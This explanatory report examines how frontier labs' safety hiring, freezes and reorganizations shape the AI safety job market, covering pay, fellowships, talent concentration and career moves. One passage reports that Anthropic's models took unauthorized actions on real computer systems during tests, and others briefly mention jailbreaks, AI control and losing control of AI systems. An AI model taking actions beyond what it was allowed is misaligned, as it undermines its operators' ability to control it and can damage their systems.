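# How growth, freezes and reorganizations of frontier lab safety teams affect the AI safety job market

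## Who hires AI safety researchers, and how one employer's decision reaches the others

AI safety is the work of finding, measuring and reducing the dangers of artificial intelligence systems. These include people using AI to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and AI systems acting against the intentions of the people who run them. A large share of the people who do this work have jobs at frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Charities, government bodies and universities recruit from the same small pool of people, so it affects them when a lab hires quickly, stops hiring or breaks up a team.

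### What the work consists of

Alignment researchers look for ways to train and test models so that the models stay what Anthropic calls "helpful, honest, and harmless". Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally to check what its answers alone cannot show. Dangerous-capability testing measures what harm a model could do if misused or acting on its own. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* does this testing for cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Misuse safeguards keep users from getting harmful help from a model, including through jailbreaks (prompts that get round its rules). Policy work turns such findings into company rules, government standards and laws.

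The boundary between safety staff and other staff is loose. When Anthropic set up a research team for safeguards, it placed the team beside a larger organization that builds deployment infrastructure and maintains the rules for users. Someone counting safety staff could reasonably include or exclude that organization's engineers. A safety team is a named group inside a lab whose main work is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of its models. Safety headcount is the number of people whose main job is safety, whichever team they are on. Some employers instead count full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time researchers count as one.

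### The employers, their money and what they can offer

Frontier labs fund safety work with investment and customer revenue. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes how this money compounds. Computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. That 2026 paper is about human rights in Europe, but the same cycle explains why a safety researcher at a lab can run experiments that are out of reach elsewhere, often on unreleased models.

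Labs also pay the most. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, put base pay for senior technical staff in the labs' European offices at $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000. These figures are based on salary reports from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi and exclude company shares, which can be a large part of a lab's offer.

Safety researchers who join a frontier lab give up some control over what they publish. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved to Anthropic from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), describes his terms in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there. He may write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Carlsmith agreed to these terms with the company before he joined,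 so other employees may have less freedom to publish.

Nonprofit research groups get most of their money from philanthropy. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists its larger gifts on its *Support Us* page: $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and, three months earlier, $600,000 for computing. Nonprofits have to raise money for computing power as well as salaries. They can choose what to study and publish, but they generally get access to an unreleased model only if a lab agrees.

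Independent evaluators are organizations outside the labs that test models or review the labs' safety claims. Some are also nonprofits, including METR, which studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Most of METR's income comes from donors, and a little comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs, but it depends partly on the labs' cooperation because it uses free model access that they provide. Its staff can publish evidence about several labs' models. *Regulating AI Agents* gives METR's pay for technical roles as $200,000 to $340,000.

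Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year, priority use of national supercomputers and access to leading models before release, according to its *About* page. Its *Careers* page also lists freedom to pursue research "without product pressure" and opportunities to publish. AISI pays well below what labs do. The advert *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* offered £65,000 to £145,000. The European AI Office offers less. *Regulating AI Agents* reports base pay of $52,000 to $109,000 for its senior technical staff, and found no clear plan for how the office would get the computing power it needs to test frontier models.

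Universities depend heavily on research grants, which have become harder to win. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that in the 2025 fiscal year the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants from a steady budget, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. It also cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing power. Academics can usually publish what they like, but this freedom is of limited use for research on frontier models. As *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out, a researcher may be free to investigate a system but have no practical means of doing so.

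This list is not complete. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, including some from think tanks and for-profit safety companies, according to the forum post *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*.

### Jobs, openings and teams

News about labs is often about teams, while people looking for work care about openings. Neither is the same as the number of jobs.

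The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* include everyone on the payroll in employment. A job counts as an opening only if there is a specific position, the work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside, which excludes posts open only to internal transfers.

With that in hand, the events in question are easy to define:

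- **Growth** is a rise in safety headcount.
- A **hiring freeze** is a period in which an employer opens no new posts. Some freezes still allow backfilling, which means hiring someone to replace a person who has left.
- A **reorganization** changes who reports to whom or which team does what.
- **Disbanding** is a reorganization that ends a named team, whether the lab dismisses its members, moves them or loses them.

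The table shows how several events would each separately affect a hypothetical lab that starts with one safety team of ten people and no openings. "Jobs" means people doing safety work at the lab, and "openings" means posts the lab is trying to fill from outside.

| What happens | Safety teams | Safety jobs | Openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: the lab advertises two new posts and fills them | 1 | 10, then 12 | 2, then 0 |
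| Growth: two product engineers transfer into the team | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Freeze with backfilling: two people quit and the lab replaces them | 1 | 8, then 10 | 2, then 0 |
| Freeze without backfilling: two people quit | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Reorganization: the team splits in half | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Disbanding: all ten join other teams and keep doing safety work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Disbanding: five keep doing safety work, three move to product work, two leave | 0 | 5 | 0 |

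An outsider cannot tell from job adverts whether an employer is growing or only replacing people who leave during a hiring freeze. *Jobs and Matches* (Mercan and Schoefer, 2020) reports that employers in the labour market as a whole class 56% of vacancies as replacements for people who quit. The share is probably lower in a fast-growing field, but it will not be zero. Counts of adverts therefore measure recruiting and are weak evidence of the field's size. The same limit applies to the largest collection of adverts covered here, the 80,000 Hours job board postings from March 2023 to March 2026 used in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*.

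The opposite mistake is just as easy. AISI reported more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, and in November its careers page listed no open technical roles. There were plenty of jobs and, on that page at least, no openings. (Employers also recruit by word of mouth, which the American definition counts.)

Both disbandings in the table would produce the same headline, but one keeps every safety job and the other removes half of them. Counting departures would miss most of the loss in the second case, because eight of the ten people still work for the lab.

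### Four routes from one employer to the rest

Suppose the lab fills its two new posts with researchers from an evaluator. The evaluator fills their old posts with researchers from a university, and the university replaces them with two people new to the field. The two new jobs have led to six openings at three employers. Economists call this a vacancy chain. If the university had left its posts empty, the lab would still have gained two people, but the university would have lost two and the field would be no larger.

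Which of these happens depends on how badly employers need to refill a post. The Philadelphia Fed's *Replacement Hiring Means Job Vacancies Beget More Vacancies* explains this with a model by the economists Michael Elsby, Ryan Michaels and David Ratner. When an empty post is costly, one firm's hiring sets off hiring at others, until the rising cost of recruitment ends the chain. When it is not, a surge of hiring at some firms crowds out hiring at the rest, because more employers are competing for the same workers. The economists' data fit the first case better. More than 40% of employers had the same number of staff a year later, which suggests that they aim for a fixed size and refill posts to keep it. But those data cover American private employers of every kind, up to 2014. A safety nonprofit may want a replacement just as badly but be unable to find or afford one.

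When a lab freezes hiring, fewer people leave the evaluator to join it. The evaluator's director benefits from keeping staff, but graduates looking for a first job find fewer openings there.

When labs raise their salary offers, a nonprofit that wants the same people must find more money or hire fewer of them. A salary budget of $3 million pays for fifteen researchers at $200,000 each, or six at $500,000. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, described this problem in an undated appeal for donations, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. She wrote that METR needs people who might otherwise work at a lab, because it has to understand the labs' increasingly complex safety arguments, and that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made its recruiting depend partly on its fundraising.

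METR did raise its offers. By August 2026 it was advertising posts at up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Barnes now said that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of suitable people. Few employers can raise pay like this. The European AI Office, for instance, has to follow the European Commission's pay grades and hiring rules.

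People who change employers take with them skills, contacts and knowledge of how a lab works. They move both into and out of labs. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start METR, and Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became AISI's chief technology officer, while Carlsmith went from a grantmaker to a lab. The effect on an employer depends on its net flow, which is the number of people it gains from another employer minus the number it loses to it. If a lab hires four researchers from an evaluator and three go the other way, the lab has a net gain of one. The field has gained nobody, though the evaluator may have gained three people who know the lab from the inside.

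**The signal to people choosing a career.** Students and mid-career engineers rely partly on the news when deciding whether to retrain, well before they apply for a particular post. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete safety fellowships in 2026, although many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Because retraining takes time, people drawn in by a hiring boom may finish during a freeze. The news they hear may also differ from what happened to jobs. For example, the news that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024 could put off a student who didn't know how many of the team's members were still doing safety work.

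### Where opinions divide

Some observers think growth at the labs creates safety careers, both directly and by drawing new people into the field. Others think the labs take people from nonprofits, governments and universities that need them more. Still others think safety jobs at labs are too insecure to build a career or a field on, because a company can end them whenever its priorities change.

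These views can all be partly true, since a lab can create jobs, drain its neighbours and later cut the jobs it created. They part on five questions of fact:

- How large a share of safety staff do the labs employ?
- Do reorganizations remove safety jobs, or only move and rename them?
- Where do people go when they leave a lab's safety team?
- Does lab hiring enlarge the field, or does it move people around within it?
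- What do hiring freezes do to the number of openings, at the labs and elsewhere?

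## The view that lab growth creates safety careers

People who welcome the growth of lab safety teams argue that labs can pay for safety jobs no one else can fund, that some safety work needs a lab's own models and computing power, and that labs train newcomers who later work elsewhere. If these claims hold, a growing lab adds jobs to the field now and supplies other employers with experienced people later. Supporters usually limit the argument to jobs whose main purpose is to reduce the dangers of AI, because most lab staff build or sell more capable AI.

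### What a lab can offer

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post by someone about to join a lab's safety team, gives access as one of the main arguments in favour. Some researchers build "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave so that safety techniques can be tested on them. Others look for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people. Both groups benefit from a lab's unreleased models and its equipment for training and running them. A lab can also pay for contractors or data labellers at short notice.

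The post also argues that lab researchers have a shorter route to impact. An outside researcher affects a future model only if someone at the lab reads the work, thinks it good enough to change plans, and uses it. Inside the lab, a manager is responsible for making that happen. This matters more if very capable AI is only a few years away, because outside ideas may arrive too late. For example, Anthropic says a participant in its own training programme developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks, and that the company made the method a key part of its safeguards.

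Newcomers at a lab learn from experienced colleagues and can save enough to take riskier work later. The post reports that former lab staff generally have good prospects, find it easy to raise venture capital, and can get people in power to listen to them. For example, a former OpenAI employee testified to a US Senate committee. A lab's hiring could eventually help other employers in this way. Beth Barnes of METR and Jade Leung of AISI both fit the pattern, but two prominent people are weak evidence of how common it is.

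The post's arguments against lab work affect the three claims differently. Many more people want lab safety jobs than labs can hire, so the next candidate might have done the job almost as well. That should lower a successful applicant's estimate of their own impact, but the position is still an extra job. The arguments do more to weaken the claim about access. According to the post, most promising lines of safety research began outside the labs, which adopted them later. One is AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, which the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered. A commenter adds that lab infrastructure allows bigger experiments but makes small ones more of a nuisance.

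Labs pay employees partly in shares that they receive in stages over several years. This gives employees a reason to stay longer, which weakens the claim that they later work elsewhere.

The claim about money is too strong, because donors can match a lab's base pay for some posts. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) offered $174,000 to $253,000 plus shares. The nonprofit MATS pays researchers on its residency $155,000 to $285,000, with no preset limit on computing, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). METR has advertised posts at up to $503,000. But donors cannot offer shares in a fast-growing company, and they can fund fewer posts. The MATS residency, for example, takes at most 30 people a year.

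### Anthropic's entry routes

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a pilot in March 2025. Anthropic said that safety research needed "a broader pool of researchers" and that many talented engineers and scientists did not know how to move into the field. It planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months and aimed the program mainly at mid-career technical people.

By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part in Anthropic's fellowship, which now runs for four months at a time. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with a mentor. Fellows aim to produce something public, usually a paper, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. The company has also advertised for a programme lead.

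Fellows are not Anthropic employees. In its job description for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic offered each fellow $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing over four months. At those rates, 200 fellowships would cost about $25 million, more than Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million gift to Epoch AI. Few funders of safety work could easily pay for training on this scale.

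According to a May 2026 estimate cited by cleverhack, Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 fellowship applicants, compared with 3% to 10% at other selective full-time programmes. Applicants must also already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because the company does not sponsor visas for fellows.

Not every fellow works on safety. By April 2026 Anthropic had opened separate streams for AI security, economics and societal impacts, machine-learning systems and performance, and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for success at tasks). The last two are mostly about building better models. Anthropic doesn't break down its total of 200 fellows by stream, so that figure may overstate how many people the programme has trained in safety.

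The access argument applies only weakly to the fellowship. Fellows mainly use open-source models and the same paid access to commercial models that any customer can buy, both of which a well-funded nonprofit could provide. A nonprofit would find it harder to provide several months of regular advice from people who work on Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

In late October 2026 Anthropic opened a route for more senior people, the Anthropic Residency. It is for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technology companies and staff-level engineers (a senior grade) who want to move into AI research. They need no background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks. Residents also get a mentor, time to study, a computing budget and access to frontier models. Anthropic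 reasons that the ability to choose and frame a research problem matters more as AI models improve, and that senior people in other fields often have it already.

The Residency's design supports the optimistic view better than the fellowship's does. If a physics professor retrains and stays, AI research gains a researcher without a safety nonprofit losing an employee. But applications closed only on November 22, so nobody knows yet how many residents will stay, and they may not all work on safety. The company hopes they will continue in "AI research", at Anthropic or elsewhere. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a copy of the British listing, includes machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning among the host teams.

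A third route is even harder to classify. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, starting in January 2027, to people with a doctorate or similar experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. Technical safety programmes have little room for these people. But much of their work will be testing and improving Claude's reasoning in their own subjects. A lawyer who writes exercises that make Claude better at law has a well-paid lab job whose main purpose is probably not safety.

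### Programmes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's fellowship is a pilot for outside researchers that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to support independent research and "develop the next generation of talent". Fellows get a mentor, a stipend and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to the company's internal systems. They must produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* reports pay and a computing budget equal to those of Anthropic's fellowship.

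The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that the announcement reached social media hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. A fellowship for outsiders does not replace permanent jobs inside the company. It could still bring new people into the field, but the first fellows have not finished yet.

Google DeepMind supports newcomers through other organizations. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist on its AGI Safety & Alignment team, is among the mentors at MATS in London. The nonprofit's ten-week autumn programme had mentors from all three labs (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*). In June 2026 Google DeepMind also joined several funders in offering researchers up to $10 million for work on the safety of many AI systems acting together (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Grants like these can pay for research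 at a university or nonprofit, so researchers don't have to join a lab.

The table compares pay at yearly rates, although none of these programmes lasts a year.

| Programme | For whom | Length | Pay at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Technical people at any career stage | 4 months | About $200,000 |
| Anthropic Residency | Professors, founders, senior engineers | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000 to $500,000 |
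| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | Philosophers, lawyers, economists and others | 4 months | $300,000 to $500,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Outside researchers and practitioners | Almost 5 months | About $200,000 |
| MATS autumn fellowship | People entering safety research | 10 weeks | $60,000, plus housing, meals and travel |

A mid-career engineer with a mortgage may be able to afford to take a lab's fellowship but not the one at MATS, which pays less. If so, the labs' money brings in people who couldn't afford to do donor-funded training. The higher pay also gives someone with both offers a strong reason to choose the lab.

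### A wider range of safety jobs

Labs are also hiring specialists who would not have thought of themselves as AI safety workers a few years ago. Axios' *Help wanted* reported that Anthropic had 32 openings in July 2026 for people to prevent misuse of its models. The jobs covered risks including chemicals and explosives, nuclear and radiological weapons, financial scams and cybercrime, and most paid in the middle or upper $200,000s. Anthropic wanted people who could think like someone trying to avoid detection, test its models that way and help fix the weaknesses they found. OpenAI was looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at $295,000 to $445,000.

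These posts mostly suit different people than alignment research does. An alignment team needs someone who can design and run experiments on AI models. An analyst of nuclear misuse has to recognize which questions would help a person build a weapon, which people are more likely to learn in a weapons laboratory, an intelligence agency or the nuclear industry. The two groups overlap in cybersecurity and jailbreak research, where a good candidate might suit either kind of team. Otherwise, a graduate trained in interpretability gains little from an opening for an explosives expert.

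That partly supports the optimistic view, since the lab can fill such a post without taking anyone from a safety nonprofit. But it may draw the expert away from government agencies, which also need people who understand nuclear weapons. Axios concluded that talent was "flocking to the private sector instead of government".

The wider definition also affects how to read news of growth. Anthropic told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety. If a lab adds 30 misuse analysts and no alignment researchers, its safety headcount rises by 30, but the job prospects of aspiring alignment researchers stay the same.

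### Growth by reassignment

A lab can also expand its safety work by reassigning staff, without advertising any jobs. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. The company published this account on August 31, after several incidents in which its models had taken unauthorized actions on real computer systems during tests. The account mentions no new hires.

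The reassignment involved almost five times as many people as the 32 misuse openings, but it created no openings for outside applicants. A reassignment could even reduce openings for a while if existing staff do work the lab would otherwise have hired for. It could also lead to hiring later if managers find they need more people permanently.

Other employers have less to fear from this kind of growth, because it takes nobody from a nonprofit or a government institute. The growth may not last, however. Each of Anthropic's teams had to meet set criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Much of the work was also ordinary computer security and reliability, which only partly overlaps with AI safety. The episode shows that a lab can redirect many people quickly, but it is poor evidence that the lab created 150 safety careers.

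### Training or recruiting?

The obvious objection to the third claim is that a lab's training programme is also a recruiting channel. Anthropic's job description for its 2026 cohorts of fellows listed interest in a full-time role at the company among the signs of a good fit, and said that strong performance might indicate that a fellow would suit the company. An employer learns far more about a candidate from four months of joint work than from a few interviews.

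A fellowship that recruits for a lab can still add people to the field, as when a mathematician with no safety experience becomes a fellow and then takes a safety job at Anthropic. The recruiting objection applies to the further claim that labs train people for other employers, and there are few published figures on that.

Anthropic said in the job description for the May and July cohorts that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. By April, it was putting the share who received offers at 25% to 50%. In the autumn, it reported that over 35% of past fellows had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. These figures do not show a trend, because they cover different sets of cohorts, and the first two count offers while the third counts people who joined. If the latest share applies to all 200 fellows, about 70 have joined.

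That leaves up to 130 others. Anthropic says it has "supported many more fellows" to work full-time on safety at other organizations, which could mean more than 70 people or just many additional people. It does not say how many went to nonprofits, governments, universities or rival labs.

Better data would cover every fellow, including those who left the field. For each cohort, Anthropic could publish what people were doing before the fellowship, just after it, and one and two years later. Suppose 35 out of 100 fellows join Anthropic. If another 45 take safety jobs elsewhere, the programme supplies more people to other employers than to Anthropic. If only 10 do, it is mainly a recruiting channel, though it may still bring people into the field. If most of the 100 already worked in safety or had come through programmes such as MATS, Anthropic has largely selected people who were already in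 the field. The one-year and two-year follow-ups matter because a fellow who starts at a nonprofit may move to a lab a year later.

Even a full list of where fellows went next would not show how many careers the programme had created. Anthropic picks such a small share of applicants that many fellows might have found safety jobs anyway. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place at the last stage. If 80% of fellows and 60% of those applicants were working in safety two years later, the fellowship would account for about 20 extra careers per hundred fellows, rather than 80.

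## The view that lab hiring weakens nonprofits, government and universities

Critics of lab hiring usually accept that a safety job at a lab can be good for the person who takes it and for the lab. They worry about what other employers lose. Their argument has three premises:

- Few people have much experience of AI safety work.
- Labs can outbid other employers for those people.
- Nonprofits, governments and universities do work that labs cannot do in their place, such as independent testing, public advice and teaching.

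Suppose an evaluator employs two senior researchers who each supervise four juniors, and a lab hires one of the two at twice the salary. The evaluator must then give the remaining senior researcher eight people to supervise or cut four junior jobs, and it may have to turn down a test that no one else was going to run. The lab bears none of this harm, so a hire can benefit both the lab and the researcher and still leave the field worse off.

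### Scarce people and high offers

The shortage is mainly of senior people. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented juniors and too few people to supervise them. Because a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors well, even organizations with funding turned away promising candidates and looked for people who could already work independently.

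*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes similar shortages of senior operations staff and grantmakers. It cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and that together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A lab that hired three of them would take 5% to 10% of all AI safety grantmakers. Research managers are scarce too, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), because the job requires management experience and social skills as well as some knowledge of the research.

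These sources are less independent than they look. The 80,000 Hours article came out of a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and guided its interview study, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. That paper also found no systematic data on whether the field is short of leaders. The premise of a shortage is fairly safe for research supervisors, since the people reporting it are the ones trying to hire them, but it does not extend to beginners. A lab that hires someone fresh from a fellowship probably does little harm to other employers, because many of them are turning such people away.

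The critics are mostly right about pay. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was offering a base salary of $550,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on measuring and limiting severe risks. METR's highest advertised salary is close to that, but it has no shares to offer. Governments pay much less. Fortune (2024) wrote that the US government could not compete with private salaries, and suggested that it might instead attract people disillusioned by the technology industry's pursuit of profit.

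Money is only part of the attraction, though. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese article on competition for AI talent, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money and not the mission. But his warning covers all kinds of staff, and safety researchers often give other reasons for joining, such as access to unreleased models or influence over a company's decisions. Some of them would still join a lab even if donors matched every lab salary.

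### Work that has to happen outside

A lab cannot be an independent check on itself, even if it tests its own models thoroughly. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic in late August 2026 to join METR, makes this case from experience in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He argues that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety, even when its staff mean well, and that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants labs to disclose more about their progress, report accidents and near misses, and submit to outside assessment. Safety staff inside a lab can support these demands, but they cannot be the outside assessors.

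Governments also need advice from people who understand the technology and do not work for the companies that governments might regulate. Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined Britain's AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that all areas of safety were short of people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. He asked many people whether he should go, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. His article is also a recruiting notice, so it argues strongly for government work.

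However, outside testers need access to models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. More testers will not much help a government institute that has no access to a model, so the critics' argument is strongest where access is secure. A lab can weaken outside testing by withholding its models as well as by hiring the testers.

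Some safety work, however, can only be done inside frontier labs. People interviewed by MATS Research said that nobody outside one can study how to build a safety measure into a product without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. This work takes senior software engineers, and labs mostly fill these posts from their own engineering staff, who already know the systems. Expanding it therefore takes few people from nonprofits.

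### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith takes the critics' argument seriously, but he joined the lab anyway. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, where he came to lead the team that investigated its main beliefs about AI, including how soon very capable systems might arrive and how dangerous they might be. He left at the end of October 2025 to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic's model should think and behave.

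One objection he considers is that Anthropic is already "sucking up too much of the AI safety community's talent". (By one rough estimate, it now employs more than half of that talent.) Carlsmith lists several ways this could do harm:

- People who work together may come to think alike.
- They may become less willing to speak out against Anthropic.
- Working there may carry too much prestige.
- Some of them would be more useful elsewhere.
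- If so much of the field is in one company, that company's failures become the field's failures.

He calls this "a real concern" and says that safety researchers should think hard about whether they would be more useful at a nonprofit, in government or at another AI company. His reasons for going to Anthropic are that the work on Claude's constitution suits him unusually well and is better done there, and that having many safety-minded colleagues in one place also has benefits. Beyond that, he writes, he is "mostly just biting the bullet".

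Carlsmith believes that Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, partly because he feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without it. In footnote 11 to this passage, he concedes that the concentration of talent counts against this belief and may make the thought experiment misleading. If Anthropic did not exist, some of its safety staff might be testing models for governments or running nonprofits, so the field outside the labs could be much stronger than he pictures.

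It could also have more safety people at OpenAI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Nobody knows how those people would otherwise have split between rival labs and outside bodies, so the footnote makes Carlsmith's overall judgment less certain without reversing it. He says the judgment doesn't settle his own case anyway, because he thinks someone can do good work at a company that is bad for the world.

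Personal fit is the stronger of Carlsmith's two reasons. Only Anthropic decides what goes into Claude's constitution, and a philosopher who has written for years about AI and human values is an obvious person to help. But Carlsmith admits that this work may do little about the danger that worries him most, because better instructions won't stop AI systems that disobey them. He gives several reasons for trying anyway, including that even an obedient model could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were badly chosen.

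He also leaves out the comparison that matters most to the critics. He writes that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and he declines to explain his thinking on that. He is entitled to keep it private, but without it readers cannot weigh what Anthropic gained against what Open Philanthropy or another employer lost.

Researchers benefit from having like-minded colleagues, but as a lab grows, the tenth colleague with the same interests probably helps more than the hundredth. Working closely together also encourages people to think alike, and each additional hire makes the field depend a little more on one company.

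Carlsmith's case is weakest where he accepts the concern about concentration but joins anyway. Every candidate can truthfully say that one more person at Anthropic hardly changes how concentrated the field is. If they all act on that reasoning, the concentration keeps growing even though each of them thinks it harmful. In another footnote, Carlsmith mentions acting on a policy one would want people in similar positions to follow, but he applies it to working for harmful institutions in general. The idea would be more useful to his case here. A policy of joining only for work that one is unusually suited to and that only the lab can offer would still have let him join, but it would have kept many people with more general skills at nonprofits and in government.

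Readers of the post disagreed about Carlsmith's decision. One wrote that it "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and that he could do more as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Another, replying more warmly to the announcement, said that many people who could join Anthropic could do something more ambitious, but that outsiders know too little about a candidate's fit and motivation to judge. A third hoped he would help others decide how far to trust the company, which is hard to do from outside.

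Some evidence on two of the harms emerged in the year after Carlsmith's move. In November 2026 Nolan quoted sharp public criticism of Anthropic from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and reported that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic two months earlier, had joined a protest outside its headquarters. Neither worked for Anthropic at the time. That fits the worry about silence, though employees may find it easier to warn about AI than to criticize their employer. Carlsmith wrote in the post announcing his move that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and Benton reports that his former manager at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, publicly puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

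Anthropic sold shares to the public that November. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, but had fallen closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. A field with a large part of its staff in one company is exposed to swings like that.

Safety researchers can also be too concentrated at one lab. The forum post *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* suggests that an extra safety researcher might be more useful at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic. One commenter argues that Google DeepMind is so much larger and more bureaucratic that newcomers would struggle to influence it.

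### Other moves, in both directions

Carlsmith followed Holden Karnofsky to Anthropic. Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and ran it for years, then was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* describes his work at Anthropic as designing its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. Anthropic confirmed to Mathews and Goldman (2025) that he joined in January 2025. They also noted that he is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. His case may therefore be weak evidence of what draws other people from funders to labs.

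Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute. During her year there, the institute reached agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in February 2025, shortly after a change of president put the institute's direction in doubt, so she may not have left in order to join Anthropic. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* lists her as head of Beneficial Deployments, which this report does not count as a safety post.

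Two other moves were into diplomacy and government relations. Michael Sellitto worked on cybersecurity policy at the White House and then helped set up Stanford's institute for human-centred AI before becoming Anthropic's head of global affairs, according to CNAS's *Michael Sellitto*. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment until July 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* reports his appointment to a new, more senior global affairs post. Cuéllar had also helped oversee Anthropic as a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses part of the company's board, and Anthropic said he stepped down from the trust to take the job.

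Of these five people, only Carlsmith and Karnofsky clearly brought AI safety experience from an outside organization to a safety job at a lab. The other three brought knowledge of government, which nonprofits and public bodies also need.

People also leave labs for government and nonprofits. When Irving joined AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, it was already praising the "remarkable people who have chosen to leave industry", and it named Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, as one of them. In September 2026 the British government made her the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Benton's move to METR is another example. Not everyone who leaves a funder goes to a lab, either. Two of Carlsmith's colleagues at Open Philanthropy left for nonprofits in 2025,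 Tom Davidson for Forethought and Lukas Finnveden for Redwood Research.

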